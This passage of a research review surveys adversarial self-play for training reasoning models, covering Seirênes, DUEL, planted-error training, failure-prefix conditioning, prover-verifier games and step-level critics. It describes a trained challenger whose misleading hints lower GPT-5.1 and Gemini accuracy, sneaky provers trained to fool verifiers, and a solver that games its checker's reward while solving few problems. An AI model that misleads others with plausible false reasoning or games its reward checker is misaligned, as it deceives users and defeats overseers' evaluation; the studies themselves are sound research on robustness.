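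Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If the solver gets a question right half the time and the hint has no effect, the two measured rates will still typically differ by about two attempts in eight. So the challenger's individual rewards are quite noisy, although the noise averages out over thousands of questions.

The system then applies GRPO to the plain attempts and to the attempts with hints, and it makes each hint more or less likely in proportion to its reward. The updates on plain attempts are the same as in ordinary training, so Seirênes keeps normal reinforcement learning and adds a challenger to it.

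### Against ordinary training on the same budget

Zhang and colleagues trained three models and tested them on seven sets of mathematics problems, mostly from competitions, without any hints. DAPO and Dr.GRPO are improved versions of GRPO and had the same training budget as Seirênes. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Model | Before training | DAPO | Dr.GRPO | Seirênes | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
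| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8 | 17.4 | – | 22.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.8 | 52.1 | 53.7 | 58.0 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56.7 | 60.1 | – | 63.9 | 7.2 |

Ordinary training accounts for 40% to 58% of each gain. Seirênes's lead over the best ordinary method was 5.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 4.3 for Qwen3-4B and 3.8 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. This is much better evidence about clean accuracy than the GASP paper offers, because both methods had the same budget and the solver saw no misleading reasoning in the test. The improvement also held on the 2026 AIME and HMMT competitions, which took place after the release of all three models, so the models can't have memorised the answers. The comparison would be firmer if Zhang and colleagues had repeated the training and reported how much the results varied.

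A separate control compared Seirênes with two versions of DAPO, training each for 40 hours on identical hardware. One version of DAPO made eight attempts per question and the other made 24. Seirênes also makes 24 attempts, eight without a hint and eight with each of its two hints. It learned fastest on the 2025 AIME, finished highest, and was still improving when time ran out, so the extra attempts alone don't explain its lead. But the exam has only 30 problems, so the curves are only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

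More hints per question also helped. Even one hint brought a clear improvement over training without a challenger, and four did better than two, although Zhang and colleagues didn't have enough compute to finish training with four. They offset part of the extra computation by dropping questions that the solver got right in every attempt, with and without hints. By step 206, they had dropped about half of the 6,853 questions for Qwen3-4B, which saved an estimated third of the computation.

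None of these controls tests whether the hints need to be misleading. Adding any text to a question gives the solver several versions of it, and that variety might help by itself. A control with harmless or irrelevant hints and the same training budget would settle this. Zhang and colleagues compare Seirênes with four methods that use helpful guidance, the best of which reached 53.3% with Qwen3-4B, but other researchers had trained those models with different data and budgets. They also found that hints prepared in advance helped less than hints from a challenger that kept learning.

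### Resistance to other kinds of distraction

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the training protects the solver from changes to problems it had not practised on. MATH-Perturb alters the structure and numbers of competition problems. The other three tests add distracting text that leaves the right answer unchanged. GSMIR adds it to grade-school word problems, and the other two add it to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The results are for Qwen3-4B.

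| Test | What the score measures | Before training | Seirênes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Perturb, hard | Accuracy | 73.9 | 79.1 |
| MATH-Perturb, simple | Accuracy | 93.9 | 97.4 |
| GSMIR | Accuracy lost to distraction | 2.96 | 3.05 |
| MMLU with distractors | Accuracy lost to distraction | 9.39 | 4.91 |
| OpenBookQA with distractors | Accuracy lost to distraction | 19.03 | 16.21 |

The accuracy loss on MMLU nearly halved, even though the training used only mathematics. On GSMIR, the solver was no harder to distract than before. It had lost only 3 points there before training, so it had little room to improve, but GSMIR is also the test closest to the training subject. The higher accuracy on MATH-Perturb may simply reflect a better solver, since clean accuracy rose as well.

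The paper's table shows that Seirênes made Qwen3-4B less distractible in two of three tests. Ordinary training on the same budget might have done the same, but the table includes no model trained with DAPO or Dr.GRPO. Three models trained with helpful hints lost slightly more to distraction on average than the original model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that practice with helpful hints may make a model too trusting, but they don't claim to have shown this.

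### A challenger that misleads stronger models

The training also produces a model that is good at misleading other models. Zhang and colleagues had the trained 4-billion-parameter challenger write one hint for each problem in seven benchmarks and gave the hints to two much larger commercial models. GPT-5.1's overall accuracy fell from 39.6% to 35.7%, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 78.4% to 73.2%. The largest drop was Gemini's on IMO-Bench, a set of olympiad problems, from 67.2% to 54.3%.

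Many of the inspected hints begin with a valid step and then make an unjustified leap, as in the Cauchy–Schwarz example. The experiment doesn't measure how much of this skill came from the training, because it included no hints from the same model before training. GPT-5.1 solved only 43.3% of the 2024 AIME without hints, which suggests that it ran with little or no built-in reasoning. A version that reasoned at length might resist the hints better.

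Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that others could use such a challenger to attack reasoning systems, and they leave the question of controlled release open. A drop of 4 or 5 points is modest, and a user could also mislead a model by writing a bad hint by hand. But a small trained challenger can write such hints for thousands of questions with little compute. A developer who needs only the solver could avoid part of the risk by training the two roles as separate models and keeping the challenger private.

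### Training without an answer key

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, apply the idea to models that read images as well as text. The challenger writes a true statement about an image and then changes it slightly to make it false, and the solver has to judge each version. For a sales chart, the pair might be "Sales rose from 2019 to 2020" and "Sales fell from 2019 to 2020". The challenger and the solver start as copies of one model but have separate weights. Besides its reward for misleading the solver, the challenger earns a bonus for subtle edits:

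bonus = 0.2 × exp(−5d)

Here d is the share of words that differ. Changing one word in six earns 0.087, while changing three in six earns only 0.016. Small edits are hard negatives because the wording gives the solver almost no clue, so it has to look at the image.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 64.6% to 66.0%, and three other models gained between 1.1 and 1.8 points. When the challenger wrote its false statements independently of the true ones, accuracy on chart questions fell from 85.5% to 82.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 83.4%. It seems to matter a great deal that each false statement closely resembles its true counterpart.

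DUEL needs no answer key because it relies on the challenger's own labels for which statement is true, and this is a serious weakness. If the challenger labels a true statement as false, a solver that judges it correctly loses reward and the challenger gains, so the training can favour wrong labels. The small but consistent improvements suggest that this problem stayed limited over 5,000 training steps, but Qiu and colleagues do not report how often the labels were wrong.

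Legal argument is even harder to score. In *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, Kim (2026) trained one model to write arguments that survive an opponent's rebuttal, and trained a second the same way but without the opponent. A blinded judge model preferred the first model's argument in 28 cases and the second's in 29, with 9 ties. With a stronger opponent, the result was 32 to 32. In an early test on 18 cases, the model trained with an opponent had a 29% advantage in robustness, but this disappeared when Kim extended the test to 29 cases.

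With only 57 decided cases, the results don't rule out a real benefit, since the true share of wins could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 62%. Kim also found a fault in the reward, which depended on how well the legal sources cited in an argument matched an expected list. The rebuttal was supposed to lower that score, but a good opposing lawyer cites different sources, so the rebuttal had almost no effect on the reward. The two models therefore received nearly the same training signal, and the experiment is better evidence of how easily a reward can fail to measure competition than of what competition does.

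GASP and Seirênes avoid this problem because a program can compare a numerical answer with the answer key. That restricts them to questions with short, known answers, and nearly all their training so far has been on mathematics. The largest model in any of these studies has 30 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models are thought to have. As of December 2026, no independent replication of GASP, Seirênes or DUEL is known, and no leading developer has reported using this kind of self-play to train a flagship model. Seirênes would be the easiest of the three to check because Zhang and colleagues have published its code.

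## Fixed errors compared with errors aimed at the current solver

GASP and Seirênes both train a challenger alongside the solver, so that the errors adapt as the solver improves. A simpler method is to train the solver on a fixed set of errors prepared in advance. A third is to reuse the solver's own failed attempts, without a challenger. Researchers have tried all three methods but have rarely compared them directly.

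### Planted errors in multiplication and Sudoku

The most discouraging result for a prepared stock comes from Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They took the idea from self-driving cars. One driving model that had learned only from good driving slowly drifted until it straddled the lane boundary. Its developers fixed this by shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the model to steer back. To do the same for reasoning, Wu and colleagues took a correct chain and replaced one step with three:

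1. A wrong version of the step
2. The words "Ah! I made a mistake"
3. The correct step

In the chain for 1234 × 5678, for example, one step adds 9,872 and 86,380 to get 96,252. The planted version carries an extra 1 into the ten-thousands column and gets 106,252.

The models were trained by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning chains. A fifth of the chains contained one to four planted errors, and the rest were clean. Training skipped the steps that contained planted errors, so that the models would learn to respond to errors without learning to write them. Each model had a counterpart trained only on clean chains.

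The experiment tested three small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, on multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. Each puzzle could be solved by repeatedly filling a cell that had only one possible number left. Compared with the clean twins, planted errors raised accuracy in multiplication by less than 5 points. In Sudoku they raised it by about 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 and not at all for gemma-3.

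Wu and colleagues investigated why the gains were so small by cutting reasoning chains off right after their first error and having the trained models continue. Some of these errors were planted, while the others came from the clean twins and served as a proxy for the models' own mistakes.

| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors | Twin's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
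| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |

The planted errors were plausibly realistic. For each twin, the researchers collected 100 multiplication chains with a real mistake and had their error generator write 10,000 wrong versions of the same step. The generator reproduced the twin's exact mistake at least once in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 96.0% for Llama-3.2 and 99.0% for gemma-3. They did not run this check on Sudoku, where recognition fell furthest, so a poor match between planted and real errors could explain part of that fall.

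They first suspected that the models failed because checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it. They then tried Sudoku, where checking a move is much easier than finding one, but the models still failed. They concluded that the models had learned to correct planted errors, and that this skill did not carry over to the mistakes models make in their own contexts.

A plausible reason is that the generator put errors at random steps, most of which the model could do correctly. A planted 106,252 differs from the 96,252 that the model would have written, and the model may have learned to detect that difference. When the model makes the mistake itself, the wrong number is the one it assigns the highest probability, so there is no such difference to detect. The failed corrections fit this explanation, since in a quarter of the cases where Qwen2.5 failed to correct a multiplication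 error, it wrote the same wrong step again.

Corrections also can't fully explain the Sudoku gain if Qwen2.5 recognises its own errors as rarely as its twin's. They could then fix at most 8% of its failed puzzles, which is less than the 10 points it gained. Seeing wrong moves next to right ones may have helped it choose better moves before any correction.

Wu and colleagues argue that their results help explain why reinforcement learning, which uses the model's own attempts, has been so effective at teaching self-correction. But they didn't test reinforcement learning, so their experiment doesn't show that it would have done better with the same errors. They also prompted language models to write more realistic mistakes, but the resulting text often acknowledged the mistake or contained an implausible one.

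### Flawed openings in reinforcement learning

Amjith and colleagues used errors written in advance in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B on 500 competition problems, some of which included a flawed first step, and rewarded only the final answer. They then tested it on 100 other problems, once unchanged and once with a flawed opening written by GPT-4o-mini.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after a flawed opening |
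|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 41% | 19% |
| With calculation errors | 37% | 21% |
| With reasoning errors | 38% | 23% |
| With both kinds of error | 41% | 24% |

The paper describes the lead of 24% over 19% as substantial, but 100 problems are too few to support that. The standard errors of the two scores are

√(0.24 × 0.76 / 100) = 4.3 points and √(0.19 × 0.81 / 100) = 3.9 points

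If the scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be 5.8 points, which is larger than the difference itself. The true effect could then plausibly be anywhere from a 6-point loss to a 16-point gain.

Both models answered the same problems, which can make a comparison more precise. In the best case, the model trained on flawed openings would have solved every problem the other did, plus five more. Five differences in the same direction would still arise by chance 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, of the time, so no pattern of individual answers could bring the result under the usual 5% threshold. With independent samples, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points would require roughly 1,000 problems per model.

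The experiment is weak evidence either way, and Amjith and colleagues acknowledge that the error bars overlap. They also claim that ordinary training makes a model easier to mislead, but this rests on a difference of one problem (19% against 20%). The training was also light, with 150 updates and only two attempts per problem. GRPO learns only when attempts at the same problem have different outcomes, and two attempts that each succeed 20% of the time have different outcomes in 32% of cases.

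Amjith and colleagues adapted the idea from RECAP, a safety-training method that Peng and colleagues introduced in October 2025. RECAP starts the model with short, deliberately flawed reasoning and trains it to recover. According to Amjith and colleagues, RECAP made models harder to trick into harmful answers than standard preference tuning did, but Peng and colleagues left its use in mathematics as an open problem.

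Nam and colleagues provide better evidence that planted errors can help without a challenger that learns. Their training with wrong answers in the prompt clearly improved accuracy in misleading conversations.

### Starting from the solver's own failures

A designer can collect a solver's mistakes instead of imitating them. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, using problems that a model almost always solves. Such problems are normally of little use in reinforcement learning, because a solver learns nothing from a group of attempts that are all correct. A solver that is right in 124 of 128 attempts will get all 16 attempts in a group right 60% of the time.

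Their method makes these problems useful again by starting the solver partway into a rare failure:

1. The solver, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, attempts each of the 7,500 MATH training problems 128 times.
2. The system keeps the 2,147 problems that the solver got right 121 to 127 times, and takes one wrong attempt at each.
3. It cuts each wrong attempt at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and measures how often the solver still reaches the right answer from there.
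4. It keeps the opening with a success rate closest to 50%. During training, the solver continues from that opening and earns a reward for the right final answer.

The 50% target follows from the reward. When an attempt earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)), and the learning signal grows with it. The standard deviation is 0.22 at a success rate of 95% and reaches its maximum, 0.5, at 50%.

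The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, with nothing misleading added.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| Ordinary, all 7,500 problems | 40.9% |
| Ordinary, the 2,147 nearly solved problems | 40.7% |
| Ordinary, 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty | 44.0% |
| Own failures on the 2,147 nearly solved problems | 44.5% |

Comparing the third and fifth rows isolates the effect of the failed openings, because the questions and training algorithm are the same. Choosing carefully where to cut each failed attempt mattered little, since cutting them all in half, without measuring success rates, gave 44.3%. Adding the 2,898 harder MATH problems to the failed openings lowered the average to 42.3%. Collecting the failures also takes a lot of computation, with 960,000 attempts in the first step alone.

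New problems of medium difficulty helped almost as much, so the failed openings might have worked by making easy problems harder. A second test suggests that they did more. On 131 questions, Kim and colleagues gave each model the first 30% of one of its own wrong attempts. Accuracy fell by 12.0 points for the original model, 16.9 for the model trained on medium problems, and 6.5 for the model trained on failed openings. The two trained models were about equally accurate on clean questions, so a general improvement can't explain the difference between them.

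Here the solver got better at recovering from its own errors. Training on planted errors in multiplication and Sudoku had not produced this improvement. The solver also recovered from the trained model's new failures, although the failures used in training came from the original model.

When the opening came from a correct attempt, the original model gained 20.0 points, while the model trained on failures gained only 12.1. A drawback of training on bad openings seems to be that the solver makes less use of good ones.

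### Imitating recoveries

A model's own failures may also help it without reinforcement learning. *Reflective Recovery* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from CAP-CoT's, applied supervised fine-tuning to two reasoning models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each model attempted 3,000 mathematics problems eight times each. The system cut off each failed attempt at its midpoint, sampled five new continuations from there, and kept those that reached the right answer. The model then learned to imitate these continuations, but not the failed first halves.

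The researchers cut the reasoning at the midpoint. Zhu and colleagues found that a small model's reasoning usually goes wrong early in the chain, so most of the openings probably contain an error.

The researchers also trained the same models on 6,000 correct solutions that the models had written themselves, the same number as the recoveries. On the 2025 AIME, the smaller model scored 30.0% before training, 34.7% after training on correct solutions and 37.5% after training on recoveries. The larger model scored 40.0%, 43.3% and 45.3%. Training on recoveries gave higher scores than training on correct solutions on all seven benchmarks at both sizes, although the lead was a point or less in half of these 14 comparisons.

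The result shows that supervised training on errors can work, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A model can produce a recovery only for a problem it sometimes gets wrong, so the recoveries probably came from harder problems than the correct solutions did. Chen and colleagues matched the number of examples but do not report matching their difficulty. The scores also fluctuate. With recoveries from the first round of sampling, accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 40.0% after 8,000 examples to 33.3% after 10,000.

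They also did not directly test whether the model recovers from errors more often. Instead, they counted phrases in the models' solutions to the 2024 AIME. The model trained on recoveries wrote "I was wrong" 88 times, compared with 60 for the other model, and "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 29. Such phrases are poor evidence that a model fixed an error, because Qwen2.5 often wrote that it had made a multiplication mistake but did not correct it.

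Several differences could explain why this training helped more than planted errors did. The errors and corrections were both the model's own, whereas Wu and colleagues used one stock phrase followed by a step from the correct solution. In GASP, too, repairs in the solver's own words worked much better than repairs written by GPT-5. The models trained on their own errors were also larger and had already learned some self-checking from DeepSeek-R1.

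### Freezing the challenger

Two studies varied whether the challenger learned while keeping most of the training the same. Using Qwen3-4B, Zhang and colleagues compared Seirênes, in which the challenger learns, with ordinary reinforcement learning and with two sets of misleading hints written before training. The untrained Qwen3-4B wrote one set, using the challenger's usual prompt, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the other. Both sets helped, but the solver's clean accuracy was still lower than with a learning challenger.

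The researchers traced the difference to how quickly the hints lost their effect. At each training step, they measured how far the hints lowered the solver's success rate and counted a drop of more than 5 points as a strong attack.

| Source of hints | Strong attacks, first half of training | Strong attacks, second half |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared by Qwen3-4B | 8.7% of steps | 3.9% |
| Prepared by Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9% | 1.0% |
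| Learning challenger | 18.4% | 20.4% |

Prepared hints became less effective as the solver learned to handle them, while the learning challenger stayed effective. But the challenger was already ahead in the first half, so part of its advantage may come simply from having trained to mislead. A useful control would be a fixed set of hints from a trained challenger. The much stronger Gemini misled the solver less often than the solver's own untrained model did, so being good at mathematics evidently doesn't make a model good at finding another model's weak points.

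Li and colleagues report a similar comparison in GASP's appendix for errors planted in the solver's reasoning. They either stopped training the challenger or replaced it with GPT-5, which also did not learn during training. The table shows recoverability on all of GSM8K, in percent.

| Model | Before training | Frozen challenger | GPT-5 as challenger | Learning challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9.8 | 30.8 | 74.2 | 78.5 |
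| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 10.2 | 23.1 | 75.0 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.9 | 33.2 | 78.0 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.2 | 40.2 | 83.0 | 85.7 |

When the challenger was a small untrained model kept frozen, scores fell by 45 to 57 points. But a solver trained against GPT-5, which also stayed fixed, came within 5 points of one trained against a learning challenger. Most of the loss from freezing therefore seems to come from the small model being poor at writing errors, rather than from its failure to adapt.

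However, GPT-5 also wrote the errors in the test, so a solver trained against GPT-5 had already practised on that writer's style. The learning challenger's narrow lead is more impressive given this advantage, which also makes the high scores in the GPT-5 column less impressive. A test with errors from a third writer would show how much of the skill carries over to other writers' errors.

It is also unclear what stayed frozen. The main text mentions fixed corruptions, but the appendix describes a challenger that receives no updates, which could still write a new error each time. If the solver kept seeing the same errors, some of the loss could come from repetition.

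The two studies had different results with strong outside writers: Gemini's hints were weak, while GPT-5's errors were effective. GPT-5 edited the solver's own reasoning during training, whereas Gemini's hints were about the question and were written beforehand. GPT-5 also had an advantage because it wrote the test, which Gemini did not.

Kim and colleagues tried adapting the errors to the solver without a challenger. After 600 updates, further training on the same failures brought no improvement over 44.5%. When they collected new failures from the improved solver and trained on those, the average rose to 45.0%, or to 44.8% when they cut every failure in half. Both gains are small enough that they could be variation between training runs. A fixed set of the solver's own failures may stay useful longer than a fixed set of hints, but nobody has compared the two directly.

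### What each comparison isolates

These studies differ in training method, where the errors come from, and whether the errors change with the solver. Any of these could explain a difference in results between two studies.

| Study or method | Training | Source of errors | Do the errors change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Supervised | Planted by a program | No |
| Amjith and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Planted by a language model | No |
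| Reflective Recovery | Supervised | Solver's own | Mostly no |
| Failure-prefix conditioning | Reinforcement learning | Solver's own | Refreshed once |
| Seirênes | Reinforcement learning | Misleading hints | Compared both |
| GASP | Reinforcement learning with some imitation | Planted by a challenger | Compared both |

No experiment isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because none trained the same model on the same errors with and without it. GASP succeeded and training on planted errors in Sudoku failed, but the models, tasks and challengers also differed, so reinforcement learning may not explain the difference. GASP's recoverability test also uses planted errors. The GASP models still usually failed on the closest match to Wu and colleagues' test, in which a solver has to correct its own wrong answers.

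The evidence comparing planted errors with a solver's own is better but still incomplete. The multiplication and Sudoku experiment tested the same trained models on both planted and natural errors, and they did much worse on the natural ones. Kim and colleagues isolate the benefit of adding the solver's own failures to training. The evidence still lacks a study that trains two copies of a solver in the same way, one on planted errors and the other on its own, and then tests each on new mistakes it makes itself.

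The only direct tests compare a fixed challenger with one that learns, and in both, training with the learning challenger worked better. However, the tests do not separate the effect of adaptation from the quality and freshness of the errors, and GASP's results suggest that quality accounts for most of the effect. Both tests trained only on mathematics problems, changed the model's weights, and used models with no more than 8 billion parameters. They do not show whether CAP-CoT's challenger, which influences only a prompt, has to adapt.

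The choice probably depends on which errors a developer is worried about. A solver's own failures are the more natural training material if it has to recover from its own mistakes, and they don't require a challenger to write them. A learning challenger makes more sense when the solver will read misleading text from other people or models. Nobody has yet compared the two methods using the same solver and budget, so it is unknown which one more improves accuracy on problems without misleading text.

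## Training a checker against deliberately wrong reasoning

Flawed reasoning chains can also train a checker, which can then pick the best of several finished solutions, reject a bad step while the solver is still writing, or supply the reward for training the solver. All three uses require it to catch plausible errors, which ordinary checkers often miss. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) trained a small solver only to raise its score from such a checker. The score rose above 0.9, but the solver solved fewer than 4% of the competition problems. A challenger can look for these weaknesses before a solver exploits them, so that training can fix them.

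### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model only for right answers to grade-school problems. Its solutions became longer and largely unintelligible, with several methods for each question, although the answers were still right. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

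Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller checker, the verifier. A prompt gives the prover one of two roles. The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover tries to write incorrect ones that it also accepts. Kirchner and colleagues call a prover's solutions checkable if two conditions hold for every problem x:

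- Completeness: the helpful prover's solution is correct, and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: if any prover of the same kind writes an incorrect solution to x, the verifier rejects it.

*Verify to Amplify* (2026) points out that in a system that answers "I don't know" when its checker objects, a failure of completeness can cause needless refusals, while a failure of soundness can let wrong answers through.

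Real models can meet these conditions only approximately. The training approaches them in rounds:

1. The system collects equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the starting prover and the provers of earlier rounds. A fresh verifier learns to score the right ones higher.
2. A fresh prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem, in either the helpful or the sneaky role.
3. A program compares the answers with the key, and the verifier scores the solutions.
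4. Reinforcement learning updates the prover. Its new solutions join the mixture for the next verifier.

The most successful reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of its batch:

R = V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution fits its role
R = −V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution does not fit its role
R = −1 if V′ ≤ 0

Suppose the sneaky prover works on the problem about Roger's tennis balls. A chain that scores 0.6 above average earns 0.6 if it ends in 10, which is wrong, and −0.6 if it ends in 11, the right answer. Any chain that scores below average earns −1, whatever its answer, so a wrong answer earns a positive reward only if the chain is convincing.

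A reward that prioritized being wrong worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles then quickly settled into different styles. A verifier could tell their solutions apart by style without learning anything about correctness.

They also proved a theorem about an idealised version of the game, in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover then plays its best reply. In this version, the players are at an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy, exactly when completeness and soundness hold. This is because if the verifier accepted even one wrong solution, the sneaky prover could submit it and earn more. The theorem assumes that the prover can find every possible solution, whereas a trained prover finds only some of them.

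### What the game did for accuracy and readability

Kirchner and colleagues played the game with models of the GPT-4 family on GSM8K problems and about 100,000 similar synthetic ones. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover and separately trained attackers needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that scored as high as right ones. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training compute. When the verifier had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack still worked until round 4.

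Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. The roles in CAP-CoT are also equally matched.

The helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more correctly in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and were correct much more often. The sneaky prover's errors became subtler. When GPT-4 graded the sneaky prover's solutions piece by piece, the average score rose in later rounds, but the worst piece still scored very low. The contractors also got worse at judging these solutions, although this result is from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws.

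The helpful prover remained less accurate than the model trained only for right answers, at about 60% versus 80% according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. This gap is called the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses in making its solutions easier to check. This version of the game is therefore worse than ordinary reinforcement learning for a designer who only wants a more accurate solver.

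### Solving first and explaining afterwards

The tax arises at least partly because the prover's text has to serve as both its working and its proof. Kim and Lee separated the two by training a solver for accuracy, freezing it, and then training a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. A faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong, while a sneaky translator must argue convincingly for a wrong answer.

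Unlike CAP-CoT's challenger, the sneaky translator receives the true answer, so it doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.

Kim and Lee proved that, at an equilibrium of their game, the translator is faithful and the verifier accepts every correct translation and no wrong solution. The converse also holds. The definition no longer requires correctness, because a solver can be wrong on some problems and still give checkable proofs on others.

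The proof assumes that the verifier can be a perfect classifier. A small model can't, so the theorem describes the goal of the training but doesn't guarantee that a weak verifier will reach it. The experiments also used a different reward. In the theorem, the faithful translator is rewarded for presenting the solver's wrong answers convincingly, but in practice Kim and Lee penalised it for doing so.

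They used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translators and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Trained solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so the tax almost disappeared, which was nearly certain once the translator had learned to copy the answer. Whether its text is easier to check remains open, because Kim and Lee did not test this with people. They observed that the translations became shorter and better structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. The 22.3% figure probably overstates the tax in the ordinary game, because the prover there had no room to reason before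 writing its proof, which Kim and Lee mention as another possible cause of the tax.

### Planting a single false step

A verdict on a whole solution doesn't show the solver which step went wrong. In *SPC* (Self-Play Critic), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from CAP-CoT's, trained a critic to judge one step at a time. The critic and its challenger, called the sneaky generator, both start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

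The generator first learns by imitation from PRM800K, a dataset in which people have marked individual steps as right or wrong. For pairs of right and wrong steps that continue the same partial solution, GPT-4 wrote out how to turn one into the other, starting from one of five types of error. The critic's first lessons were critiques by a reasoning model that agreed with the human labels, which GPT-4 had shortened. The game then works as follows:

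1. A solver writes a correct solution, and the system picks one of its steps at random.
2. The generator rewrites this step so that it contains an error.
3. The same solver continues several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The error counts as valid only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one.
4. The critic reads the problem, the earlier steps and the altered step, and writes a short critique with a verdict.
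5. If the critic catches the error, it earns 1 and the generator −1. If it misses the error, the rewards are reversed.

An invalid error also counts as a loss for the generator. The system trains the critic on equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts. It trains the generator on equal numbers of errors that fooled the critic, valid errors that the critic caught, and errors that did no harm to the solver.

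The validation rule removes many harmless edits without requiring people to label each step. If the generator changes "2 cans of 3 make 6 new balls" to "2 cans of 3 make 5", but the solver notices and still answers 11, the system discards the edit. The rule can still keep an edit from which the solver sometimes recovers. With only four continuations, for example, a solver that succeeds 30% of the time after an edit would fail all four in 24% of trials. The critic also gets no practice on errors that the solver repairs in any of the sampled continuations, or on errors that cancel out and leave the answer right.

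Rewarding the generator for defeating the solver was essential. Over two rounds, the share of its edits that defeated the solver rose from 21.5% to 33.6%. When training ignored the generator's failures against the solver, the share was only 12.1% after one round.

The generator and critic also have to be fairly evenly matched, because a weak generator can make the critic worse. After one round, the generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and a second round between them lowered the critic's accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues instead matched the improved generator against the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. Training on data from both rounds then raised accuracy to 77.7%.

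### How well the critic catches errors and guides a solver

The critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, from 71.0% to 75.8% on PRM800K and from 54.9% to 60.5% on DeltaBench. All three benchmarks contain human-labeled mistakes that models made without being instructed to. Each test had equal numbers of right and wrong steps, so guessing would score 50%.

The gain on DeltaBench, which includes long chains of thought from reasoning models, came from accepting more correct steps. The critic's acceptance of correct steps rose from 45.9% before the game to 68.2% after it, while the share of wrong steps it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. On PRM800K it improved at both. Fewer false alarms are useful, but practice against subtle errors was supposed to make the critic better at catching them.

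The critic guides a solver by judging each step as the solver writes it. If the critic rejects a step, the solver rewrites it, up to five times. The table gives accuracy on 500 problems from MATH.

| Solver | One chain | One chain guided by SPC | Vote over five chains | Vote over five guided chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0% | 54.5% | 55.6% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.0% | 83.0% | 82.0% | 85.2% |
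| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 87.7% | 92.3% | 92.2% | 94.0% |

One guided chain did about as well as a vote over five unguided ones. Adding the critic to the vote raised scores by another 1.8 to 7.2 points, but each guided chain uses extra compute for critiques and rewritten steps, so a larger unguided vote might have closed some of the gap. On the 2024 AIME, guidance alone lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score from 53.8% to 52.6%, while an ordinary vote raised it to 70.0%. The vote over guided chains reached 73.3%, which is one more problem out of 30.

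### Two utilities and an equilibrium

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a similar pair of roles but different rewards. A generator alters a correct step from a reference solution, and a checker labels the result right or wrong. Each cell of the table gives the generator's reward first and the checker's second.

| Altered step | Checker accepts it | Checker rejects it |
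|---|---|---|
| Actually wrong | +1, −1 | 0, +1 |
| Still right | −1, +1 | −1, −1 |

The generator loses nothing when the checker catches a real error, so it can keep trying subtle mistakes without being pushed back towards harmless edits. Each player's utility is its average reward, U, with two additions that stabilise the training:

U′ = U − τ KL(π ‖ π₀) + c H(π)

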